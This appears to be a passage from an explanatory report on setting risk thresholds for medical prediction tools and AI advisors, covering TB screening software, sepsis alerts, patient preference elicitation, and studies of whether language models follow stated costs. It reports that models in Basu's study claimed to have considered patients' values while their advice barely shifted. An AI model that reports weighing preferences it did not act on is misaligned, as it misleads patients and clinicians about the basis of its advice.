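*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of another WHO-recommended product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB.

| Version and cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | – |
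| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | +36.4% |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | +4.1% |

The new version had a slightly higher AUC (0.78 against 0.76), but it gave almost everyone higher scores. A programme that installed it and kept the old cutoff would find 17 more cases in this group but run 553 more unnecessary tests, or about 33 for each extra case. The programme would have adopted a higher cost ratio without deciding to, and might have overloaded its laboratory.

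An update can also lower scores. In preliminary results from the Stop TB Partnership, a cutoff of 50 gave a sensitivity of 97% with version 6 of CAD4TB and 90% with version 7, even though version 7 was better overall. Programmes therefore have to recheck the cutoff after each substantial update. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this, and they call the choice of threshold a programmatic decision, not just a technical one. WHO's draft specification, *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), also makes health ministries and programme managers responsible for studying whether a product is useful in their setting.

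### Sepsis: a suggested score and a local cutoff

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which alerts at standard thresholds caught 33% of sepsis cases. In that research, 12% of alerts were correct, which means about seven false alarms for each true one.

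Epic replaced that first version in 2022 with a different kind of model that hospitals can tune on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

The second version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that the score is not an absolute probability. A hospital that wants to act at a 10% risk therefore can't enter 10 as its cutoff. Epic recommended 25 for an initial evaluation, and each health system chooses its own cutoff after testing the model locally.

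Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the systems, they found the cutoff score in each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. These were not the cutoffs the hospitals used.

| Health system | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 6.7 |
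| Oregon | 29 | 88% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory | 37 | 94% | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 4.0 |

The new model did better than the old one at all four sites, but a single cutoff still wouldn't work for all of them. At Epic's suggested cutoff of 25, the new model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. Its AUC was lower at the two specialist referral centres, where more patients develop sepsis later in their stay. Those later cases may be harder to predict.

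Wong and colleagues' sensitivity figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A cutoff of 14 would therefore catch about 42% of all sepsis cases there, and no cutoff could catch the excluded ones in time.

The false alarm rate depends on whether a hospital counts patients or individual scores. The table counts patients over a whole hospital stay. A count of individual scores shows that staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Counting patients suits a decision to put someone on a watchlist, while counting scores suits an alert that calls a nurse to the bedside. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the total but doesn't make the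 remaining alerts more accurate. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

A nurse checking a false alarm isn't available for other patients, so the harm from a false alarm can change with staffing, even if everyone agrees on how bad it is to miss sepsis. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) argues that a threshold on predicted risk alone is not the best rule when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts. The paper applies this argument to records of 85,160 hospital visits at NewYork-Presbyterian, which was considering replacing a simpler set of rules with Epic's sepsis score.

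### What a general advisor lacks

In each of these systems, the cutoff triggers one main action: a specialist visit, a second reading, a sputum test or a check for sepsis. The system's owner can estimate the cost of doing that unnecessarily. A chatbot might tell one person to call an ambulance and another to see a pharmacist, so its developer would have to estimate many such costs.

The developer also doesn't know how common emergencies are among the chatbot's users. The Manila team screened one district and could watch its referral rate each week. A chatbot's users might be mostly healthy people with minor worries in one country and people with no other access to a doctor in another. A model well calibrated for the first group may not be for the second.

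Checking this requires data on outcomes, which are hard to get. If a chatbot tells someone to stay at home, its developer usually doesn't learn what happened next. If 1 in 100 users has an emergency, measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points would require following up about 13,800 users, by WHO's formula. That study would cover one recommendation from one version of the model, and a new version might need another study.

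Finally, no one is clearly responsible for a chatbot's threshold. One company trains the model, another may write its instructions, and a hospital may choose the reasoning level. Any of them can change the threshold, whereas staff in Manila who thought the cutoff was wrong could raise it with the people running the project.

A hospital can supply much of this if it narrows the task. It could limit a chatbot to one question, whether a patient who contacts the hospital should come to its emergency department now, and compare the answers with its later records of those patients. Separate software could apply the cutoff, as Yamin and colleagues suggest, and a named committee could review that cutoff after every model update. Like all four systems here, the hospital would still apply one cost ratio to all its patients, without adjusting the cutoff to how each patient weighs a miss against a false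 alarm.

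## Should the advisor ask the person?

A chatbot can ask each patient what they want, unlike an X-ray cutoff or a sepsis alert. Doctors call this kind of conversation shared decision-making. The clinician explains the options and the evidence, the patient explains what matters to them, and they decide together.

The main argument for asking is that the person bears the consequences. The man with an 8% risk of high-grade prostate cancer is the one who will have the biopsy or live with an undetected cancer. Other people also guess patients' preferences badly, even when they know the disease well.

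Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, studied patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch centres who had to choose between chemotherapy, which may extend life but is hard to tolerate, and supportive care alone. Only 3% of the clinicians surveyed beforehand thought that a decision aid would lead more patients to disagree with the clinician's preference. After using the aid, 22 of 59 patients (37%) wanted something different from what their oncologist preferred. Ten patients wanted supportive care alone, and the oncologists had preferred chemotherapy for nine of them. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, because the oncologists gave their view after the first consultation and the patients gave theirs after using the aid.

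An advisor can't correct a clinician's guess about a patient's preferences by a fixed amount, because the gap between clinicians and patients differs from one decision to another. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies. In one, patients with low rectal cancer would accept up to a 20% chance of the tumour growing back to avoid major surgery, while physicians would accept only 5%. In another, patients and physicians both wanted about 11 months of extra survival to make chemotherapy for lung cancer worthwhile. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* found that GPs in England worried more than the public did about false reassurance from tests that look for many cancers at once.

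### Five ways to ask

Researchers have several methods for finding out how someone weighs two outcomes. Each answer in this table comes from a different imaginary man.

| Method | Sample question | Answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct risk cutoff | "What is the lowest chance of cancer at which you would have a biopsy?" | 6% | 6% |
| Accepted false alarms | "How many unnecessary biopsies would you accept to find one cancer?" | 12 | 7.7% |
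| Standard gamble | "A treatment would either restore your health or kill you. What risk of death would you accept?" | A miss costs 0.20, a biopsy 0.01 | 4.8% |
| Time trade-off | "How much of your life would you give up to avoid this?" | 2 years for a miss, 1 month for a biopsy | 4.0% |
| Regret scales | "From 0 to 100, how much would you regret a missed cancer? And an unnecessary biopsy?" | 60 and 30 | 33% |

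The second row is the easiest to convert. A man who would accept 12 unnecessary biopsies has a cost ratio of 12, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 12), or 7.7%. If his risk is 8%, he should have the biopsy. If he had said 11, his threshold would be 8.3% and he should wait. When his risk is this close to the threshold, the advisor should tell him so.

The standard gamble and the time trade-off are two ways to value a state of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the gamble as a choice between living in a worse state for certain and taking a chance on either normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. If a man would accept up to a 30% risk of death to escape a cancer found late, and up to 10% to escape one found early, those states are worth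 0.70 and 0.90, so a miss loses him 0.20. If he would accept up to a 1% risk of death to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, the biopsy loses him 0.01, and his cost ratio is 20.

But few people would accept even a 1% risk of death to avoid a biopsy. If the most they would accept were 0.1%, the ratio would be 200 and the threshold 0.5%. The threshold depends heavily on how someone answers a strange question about a tiny risk.

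In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (2010), Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues object that both methods take a long time, are hard to understand and can give biased answers. They propose the two regret scales instead. In their example, a physician rates failing to give a necessary treatment at 60 and giving an unnecessary one at 30, which gives a ratio of 2 and a threshold of 33%. They wrote the questions for physicians and illustrated them with hypothetical answers, but a patient could answer them too. High ratios are awkward to express on these scales. Someone who thinks a miss is 33 times as bad as a false alarm would have to rate the miss at 100 and the false alarm at 3.

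Two of these methods can give the same person very different thresholds. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 British GPs how many patients without cancer they would refer to find one with it. The median answer was 33, which implies a threshold of 2.9%, almost exactly NICE's 3%. The GPs also rated, from 0 to 100, how bad it would be to miss a cancer and to refer a patient without one, and the median gap between the two ratings was 65 points. A GP who answered 90 and 25 would have that gap, but the ratio of those ratings is 3.6, which implies a threshold of 22%.

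The ratings also weakly predicted which patients in the study's case descriptions the GPs would refer, but the number of false alarms the GPs accepted did not predict referrals. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that even doctors think about such choices in rough categories, not exact numbers. The answers clustered around 20, 50 and the top of the scale.

### Trials of decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a choice, gives the evidence on each option and helps people work out what they care about. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care:

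- People scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge.
- They were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). The reviewers have moderate confidence in this result, which comes from 21 trials.
- They were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.
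- They regretted their decisions about as much as other people did.

The aids add little time to consultations. Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when the clinician and patient used the aid together, and no longer on average when the patient used it beforehand. These figures exclude the time patients spend on an aid by themselves. The Dutch patients with pancreatic cancer spent a median of 50 minutes per session on their online aid.

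This is good evidence for informing people and helping them think about their values. It is weaker evidence for asking one question and converting the answer into a threshold, because the aids combine information with questions and the review can't separate their effects. An advisor that asks how many biopsies someone would accept, without first explaining what a biopsy involves, offers much less than these trials tested.

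### Objections to asking

Answers depend on the wording and the range of options. The GPs' scale for false alarms stopped at 100. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013), participants chose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an enhanced one that found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The smallest trade offered was 250 false alarms per extra cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250 and the median professional 1,250. The two studies covered different decisions, but nobody could have given the same nonzero answer in both.

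It is also unclear whether the patients meant their answers. Boone and colleagues had told them that a false alarm leads to a colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in 1 case in 500. At that rate, 4,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found would cause eight or nine perforations. About a third of the participants who had accepted the worst trade-off for finding cancer changed their minds when they were reminded of the harms.

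Answers vary just as much across studies. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 false positives to save one life. It cites a breast screening study that found a figure of 48, and another in which 63% of women thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable.

The advisor can partly avoid this problem because it only needs to know whether the man's threshold is above or below 8%. So it can ask, "If 100 men like you had a biopsy, 8 would turn out to have this cancer and 92 would have had the biopsy for nothing. Would you have it?" This is the direct cutoff method applied at his own risk level, and it is little different from giving him the numbers and letting him decide. If his answer to a second question, such as one using the regret scales, favors the opposite choice, the advisor can show him the conflict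 and let him think again.

Even the direct question can produce answers that barely depend on the risk. Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2014) described symptoms with a cancer risk of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% to 3,469 people at English GP practices, and 88% wanted tests (*Preferences for cancer investigation*). *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports that 81% wanted a colonoscopy at a risk of 1% and 89% at 10%, which suggests that only about 8% of people had a threshold between 1% and 10%. An Australian survey described the symptoms without giving the percentages, and people were more inclined to skip testing when the risk was 1% or less (*Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*). That survey also included costs and waiting times, which may explain some of the difference.

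Some people want a test for reasons that a cost ratio can't capture. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, surveyed 1,018 British adults. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms, but about two thirds were in a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths and only did harm. They may value reassurance, or may not have believed the numbers. If someone answers this way, the advisor should ask what they hope to get from the test before working out a threshold.

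Many people may well have no view on unnecessary biopsies until somebody asks, in which case the question creates the preference it is meant to measure. But an advisor that doesn't ask still applies a cost ratio that the person had no part in choosing. A preference formed with good information and time to think is a better basis for advice than that ratio. In the Cochrane review, decision aids left people less unsure about their values, and most of the Dutch patients took a few days before deciding. An advisor can also ask again later if the decision allows it.

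People also differ in how well they work with numbers. In Boone and colleagues' study, three of the 75 patients couldn't complete the task, and those who refused every trade had less education on average. The advisor can help by expressing probabilities as counts of people out of 100, using simple pictures, or offering a choice between two options instead of asking for a number.

Some patients would rather be told what to do. *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients* cites a study of women with breast cancer in which 34% wanted the clinician to decide, 44% wanted to share the decision and 22% wanted to make it themselves. The advisor should respect a person's wish to hand over the decision, but it can still ask which mistake they would regret more and use the answer to make a firm recommendation.

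In an emergency there may be no time to ask about the person's values. The most common decisions in the Cochrane review were about planned treatment and screening, so its results don't carry over to a person with chest pain. In emergencies the risk is usually so far above any plausible threshold that the person's answer couldn't change the advice. If the case is less clear but delay is dangerous, the advisor should apply its declared default and send the person to the hospital. Doctors there can ask about preferences before they do anything invasive.

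### When a question is worth asking

A question about values is useful only if some answer would change the advice. Suppose again that men's thresholds are spread evenly from 5% to 20% and that each man's two costs sum to 1, so the cost of a false alarm equals his threshold, t. An advisor that doesn't ask should then use 12.5%, as before.

- At a risk p below 12.5%, it tells everyone to wait.
- That is wrong for men whose threshold is between 5% and p. Each of them loses p − t on average by waiting.
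- Adding up these losses and dividing by the width of the range gives the value of asking: (p − 0.05)² / (2 × 0.15).

Above 12.5% the advisor tells everyone to have the biopsy, and the same steps give (0.20 − p)² / (2 × 0.15).

| Risk | Advice without asking | Men who should get different advice | Value of asking, per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Wait | None | 0 |
| 8% | Wait | 20% | 0.003 |
| 12.5% | Either | 50% | 0.019 |
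| 17% | Biopsy | 20% | 0.003 |
| 25% | Biopsy | None | 0 |

An unnecessary biopsy is a loss of 0.125 on this scale for the average man. Asking 1,000 men whose risk is 8% is therefore worth about as much as sparing 24 of them an unnecessary biopsy. If their risk is 12.5%, asking is worth as much as sparing 150 of them.

These figures assume that every answer is accurate. Suppose instead that some answers are random numbers between 5% and 20%, and the advisor treats them all as accurate. At a risk of 8%, a random answer leads to a biopsy a fifth of the time, and that biopsy does the average man 0.045 of net harm. A random answer therefore does 0.009 of harm on average, three times the good of an accurate one, so asking helps only if more than three quarters of the answers are accurate. At a risk of 12.5%, random answers do no harm on average, so even unreliable answers are better than none.

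The advisor should therefore ask when the risk is well inside the disputed range, and not ask when it is outside. Near the edges, it should ask only if it can do so carefully or if the person has already hinted at a strong view. The man with an 8% risk is a borderline case. A biopsy is serious enough to justify a few minutes of explanation, but asking him without explaining could make the advice he gets worse.

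The developer still has to find the disputed range. If people's thresholds for colonoscopy are as the English survey suggests, a 5% risk is above most people's threshold, and asking is mainly useful for finding the 14% who would rather not have the test.

### Do language models ask?

Most research on medical language models that ask questions is about factual questions, such as how long the pain has lasted or whether the patient smokes. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) was an early test. It gave a model a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a second program answered the model's follow-up questions from the full record. Models of that time, such as GPT-4, never asked anything unless the prompt gave them the option. When they were prompted to ask, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered straight away from the same limited information. Better methods for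 judging when the model knew enough improved accuracy by 22.3%, though it stayed below what the models achieved with the full record.

*ALFA* (2025) later trained models to ask better clinical questions and tested them in MediQ's simulated consultations. To isolate the effect of the questions, it used one separate model throughout to decide when to stop asking and what to conclude.

Current models differ on when to ask. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic cases, showing each case with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more half the time, while Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. Choosing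 its own questions, rather than getting random ones, made Qwen somewhat more likely to commit to a diagnosis but not reliably more likely to be right.

None of these tests would reward a model for asking about the patient's values. Each scores the model on whether it reaches the correct answer, and the patient's record doesn't include how many unnecessary biopsies he would accept, so asking would only use up a turn. The questions in the free-text triage answers described earlier were also requests for medical facts, such as a glucose reading.

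*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) adds statements of patients' values to clinical cases and tests whether models act on them. It doesn't test whether models ask about values when the prompt leaves them out. A developer who wants the advisor to ask shouldn't rely on the model to ask unprompted. Separate software could trigger the question whenever the risk estimate falls inside the disputed range.

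### Whose costs count

The person using the advisor isn't always the patient. Yu, Healey and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than most boys his age but has no clear hormone deficiency. Two years of daily growth hormone injections would add perhaps 2 cm to his height. The boy might think even a chance of that is worth the injections, while his doctor and insurer might not. In the paper, GPT-4 takes the role of the doctor, the insurer or the parents when told to. The paper leaves open whose values should govern medical advice.

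When the person is a parent, the advisor should start with the harm to the child. It can ask, "How would your child cope with a night in the emergency department?" as well as how worried the parent is. The parent's lost sleep and missed work after a false alarm also matter, but they shouldn't outweigh a serious danger to the child. A 14-year-old can also answer for himself, and the advisor should suggest asking him.

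A clinician is usually reporting someone else's preferences. An advisor that asks a doctor "how bad would a missed cancer be?" may get the doctor's own view, or an answer shaped by fear of a complaint. It should ask what the patient has said and, if the doctor doesn't know, suggest finding out. The survey of British GPs gives some reassurance. The benefit they saw for patients was the strongest predictor of their referrals, followed by benefits and harms to the health service. Effects on themselves or their practice made no detectable difference. The cases were hypothetical, though, so the GPs had no patients waiting and faced no risk of legal action.

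Whether an insurer should pay for a test is a different question from whether the test is good for the patient. The insurer can reasonably set a higher threshold, as a guideline panel can, but it shouldn't put that threshold into an advisor that patients believe is acting for them. The same applies to a hospital that wants fewer visits.

A patient's own cost ratio also can't settle the whole decision. Someone who would accept 4,250 false alarms to find one cancer is asking a health service to provide thousands of colonoscopies, and other people will wait longer for theirs. The service may set a limit, and the advisor should then separate the patient's judgment from the service's: "From what you've told me, you would want this test. The health service doesn't offer it at your level of risk."

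## If the costs are stated, does the advice follow them?

Suppose the advisor asks the man with an 8% risk how many unnecessary biopsies he would accept to find one cancer. If he says 19, he should have the biopsy, and if he says 4, he should wait. An advisor that gives the same advice either way wastes his time and may mislead him, because he will assume his answer affected the advice.

Three studies from 2026 looked at whether language models act on costs or values stated in the prompt, and all three found large gaps between what the prompt stated and what the models did. Newer models that work through a problem before answering do considerably better, at least when the costs are given as numbers.

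### The costs behind a model's diagnoses

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the costs a model recommends, the costs its decisions imply and the costs it is told to use in the prompt. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in a child and colic in a crying baby. Several of these researchers later worked on the triage reanalysis.

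As in the triage reanalysis, the model gave its probability and its decision in response to separate queries. Here it could also defer by answering that it couldn't decide. Deferring adds a third cost, D, which applies whether or not the patient is ill. If the illness has probability p, the expected costs of "yes" and "no" are still (1 − p) × F and p × M, where F is the cost of a false positive and M the cost of a false negative.

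To recover the costs, Yamin and colleagues used a discrete-choice model, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. It extends the logistic curve from the triage reanalysis to three options. The cheapest option is the most likely choice, but the others keep some chance:

chance of choosing an option = e^(−its expected cost) / (sum of e^(−expected cost) over all three options)

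For a patient with a probability of 30%, and costs of F = 10, M = 40 and D = 5, the expected costs are 7 for "yes", 12 for "no" and 5 for deferring. The model therefore defers 88% of the time, answers "yes" 12% of the time and almost never answers "no". If all three costs were a tenth as large, it would defer 43% of the time, answer "yes" 35% of the time and answer "no" 21% of the time. The ratios between the costs are the same in both cases, but the model chooses the option with the lowest expected cost less consistently when the costs are smaller. Yamin and colleagues therefore report the ratios between the fitted costs, which are the ones that make the model's actual decisions most probable.

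The researchers then asked each model what the costs should be, both in general and for a particular patient, and counted how many of its decisions were consistent with those costs.

| Model | Decisions matched by the costs it recommended | Decisions matched by the costs inferred from its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24–28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32–41% | 73% |
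| Llama 4 Scout | 55–60% | 61% |

The models generally recommended weighting misses much more heavily, relative to false alarms, than they did in their own decisions. A hospital that asks a chatbot which costs to use, and likes the answer, could therefore be badly wrong to assume that the chatbot already uses those costs.

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. For Llama, the two methods score almost the same anyway. Some of the high scores also reveal little about how the model weighs the two errors, because in some tasks the models deferred on nearly every patient, and a deferral cost close to zero reproduces that behaviour.

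#### Putting the costs in the prompt

Next, the researchers stated all three costs in the prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the stated ratios more often than any other model, though it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it was the most likely to move too little, and it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

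An advisor that adjusts only partway to the stated costs gives the wrong advice only when the risk falls between its threshold and the one those costs imply. Suppose an advisor has a default cost ratio of 9 and moves halfway, on a logarithmic scale, to any ratio it is given. If the man states a ratio of 19, the advisor uses about 13, which gives a threshold of 7.1% instead of the 5% he wanted. At a risk of 8% he still gets the right advice, but at 6% the advisor would tell him to wait when, by his own standards, he should have the biopsy.

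Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each prompt would reduce total losses if the model adopted the stated costs exactly. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, but it was 0.91 when they based the predictions on the costs the model had actually adopted. So the shortfall came mostly from models adopting the wrong costs, and less from erratic choices.

#### Showing a probability changes the costs too

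A further experiment gave a probability in the prompt but no costs. The probability was the correct figure for some queries and the model's own earlier estimate for others. In both cases, it should have affected only the model's estimate of how likely the disease was.

When shown the correct probability, the models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. Predictions of how much the correct probability would help had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit (−0.26) when they assumed fixed costs, but a correlation of 0.75 when they let the costs change. The decisions also became more consistent, with a single set of costs matching 85% to 100% of them.

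More consistent decisions are welcome, but connecting a risk calculator to a hospital's chatbot may also change how cautious the chatbot is. The hospital would have to measure the chatbot's default threshold again afterward.

The prompts may exaggerate the models' failures because they defined "yes" as meaning that the patient was likely to have the condition. If the probability is 20% and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, "yes" minimises the expected cost but is literally false. A model that stuck to "no" may have been answering the question as worded. Asking whether to order a test or start treatment would avoid this problem.

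### Does a larger number move the advice the right way?

Liu and colleagues tested older and smaller models, Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), and also examined their internals. Each prompt gave the model eight facts about one of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset, and the model classified her risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompt also stated one of 11 cost ratios, in one of three wordings. The ratios ranged from a miss being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to a false alarm being 20 times as bad as a miss.

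The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to HIGH and LOW as its next word, so they could detect a shift too small to change the answer.

Their main check, the mirror test, has two halves:

1. Raise the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times the cost of a false alarm. The model should lean more towards HIGH.
2. Raise the cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 times the cost of a miss. The model should lean more towards LOW.

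To pass, a model must shift its advice in the correct direction for most patients in both halves. A model that only reacts to a bigger number in the prompt would shift its advice the same way in both.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed, both of them larger models with the original wording. When a miss became more costly, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's odds of HIGH roughly doubled on average, and when a false alarm became more costly, they fell by about a fifth. The larger Qwen's odds rose by more than half in the first case and fell by about half in the second. Both combinations also did well on a second test, which checked whether each patient's result moved in the right order across all five ratios on each side. It did for 78% of patients with Llama and 85% with Qwen.

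Both larger models failed when Liu and colleagues reworded the sentence without changing its meaning. One version was "a missed diagnosis is 20-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert". With that wording, raising the number made the larger Qwen model lean towards LOW, so it became less likely to flag a patient when a miss was described as more serious. The smaller models failed with every wording.

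#### Information the models have but don't use

The models' internal activations show that this is not simply a failure to register the costs. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple test of what information a model's activations contain. They averaged the activations separately for prompts in which misses were worse and prompts in which false alarms were worse, then used the difference between the two averages to classify prompts about new patients.

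In the largest model, the probe identified perfectly which error was worse in each of the first 30 layers. The early layers are weak evidence, since the two kinds of prompt use different words and a probe can detect that. A similar probe predicted whether the patient actually had diabetes with an AUC of about 0.83, as good as conventional prediction models on the same data. The model therefore contained both pieces of information needed for a good decision.

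The models had trouble with the size of the ratio. Replacing 2 with 20 changed the activations in much the same way whichever error the number applied to. In the largest model, the part of the change common to both errors made up 68% to 94% of the total. So the activations encoded that false negatives were worse and that the number was large, but the models mostly didn't combine the two into "false negatives are much worse".

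This evidence is observational because Liu and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. They tested whether the shifts had the right direction and order, but not whether they were the right size. The study used one dataset and required one-word answers, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. The results are a reason for caution about small models that answer instantly, which hospitals may want because they can run them on their own computers. The results are much weaker evidence about current reasoning models.

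### When patients state values in words

Few patients will volunteer a cost ratio. They are more likely to say that they want the safest option, or that they care more about quality of life than living longer. Basu tested statements like these on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

The study used two cases from Medicaid records. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each of the four models saw each case once with no statement of values and once with each of 12 statements, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

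In every usable response to a statement of values, the model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values, but the aggressiveness ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, which is 4 points. (Basu incorrectly gives 3% to 7%.) For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether treatment should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved as predicted for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude's for six each, and Gemini's for five.

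A model's acknowledgment of the patient's values is weak evidence that they affected its advice, because the response form had a box for it and the instructions told the models to take values into account. Patients and doctors should give little weight to a sentence like "I have considered your preferences". They would learn more by asking what the model would advise someone with the opposite preferences.

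The small shifts are harder to interpret. There were only two cases, with one run for each combination, and the models rated their own recommendations. No clinician checked whether a change from 3 to 4 meant a different treatment. There is also no correct amount for the ratings to move, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whether or not they like taking risks. A model that starts at 2 can also go down by only one point. By contrast, a stated cost ratio and a probability together determine the right decision.

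Basu also tried six prompt changes on GPT-5.2, using one of the cases. Making the model score each treatment against several criteria, or declare its default values first, raised the number of correct directions from four to five out of eight. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the movement. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect.

### Why some models follow stated costs

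These results seem to conflict with the triage reanalysis by Yamin and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4, and GPT-5-mini with reasoning on, followed stated ratios closely. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the model works through the calculation.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence. It tested six small models on decisions from 20 datasets in medicine, finance and other fields, with five pairs of error costs and eight ways of presenting them. When the models answered straight away, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same answer. When the prompt told them to estimate the probability, match the costs to the actions and compare the expected results in writing, three of the six made such mistakes only 5% to 8% of the time, while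 the other three still made many. The models and decisions were the same in both conditions, so the written working must account for the improvement.

General capability also affects how much the form of an instruction matters. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models equivalent instructions in three forms. In kidney disease screening, for example, a model might be told to act above a 33% risk, to treat a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to take a bet at 2 to 1. The form made much less difference to the most capable models. Weaker ones often applied different thresholds to what should have been the same decision, much as rewording affected the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

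But reasoning does not guarantee that a model's advice will follow the stated costs. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and was still the model most likely to move the wrong way on the four diagnoses. The Claude models in the triage reanalysis moved too little at every reasoning level. Tests of whether models decline to answer when a prompt penalises mistakes also provide contrary evidence, including those in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

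Better arithmetic wouldn't solve the problem Basu studied either. A model may apply a ratio of 19 perfectly and still have no good way to turn "I prefer the safest option" into a number. When the man deciding about a biopsy says this, it isn't clear which option he means, since he could be worried about cancer or sepsis. The advisor has to settle this with him before any threshold can help.

### Applying the threshold in code

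A developer can avoid relying on the model to apply the costs by giving that step to ordinary software:

1. Get the probability from a validated risk model, or from a language model whose prompt doesn't mention costs.
2. Get the person's cost ratio by asking, or use a declared default.
3. Calculate the threshold as 1/(1 + cost ratio).
4. Recommend acting if the probability is above the threshold.
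5. Give the result to the language model to explain.

Given the same probability and cost ratio, this program always gives the same recommendation, however the patient or developer words the question. Anyone can check the rule by reading it.

#### Why the first prompt should leave out the costs

Stating the costs in the prompt changes the probabilities that models report, even though costs should have no effect on how likely a disease is. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) showed this for code review in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, where a model estimates whether a proposed change to a program, called a patch, will fail its tests. They kept the patch and the other evidence the same, and compared prompts with equal costs to prompts in which accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much as rejecting a good one.

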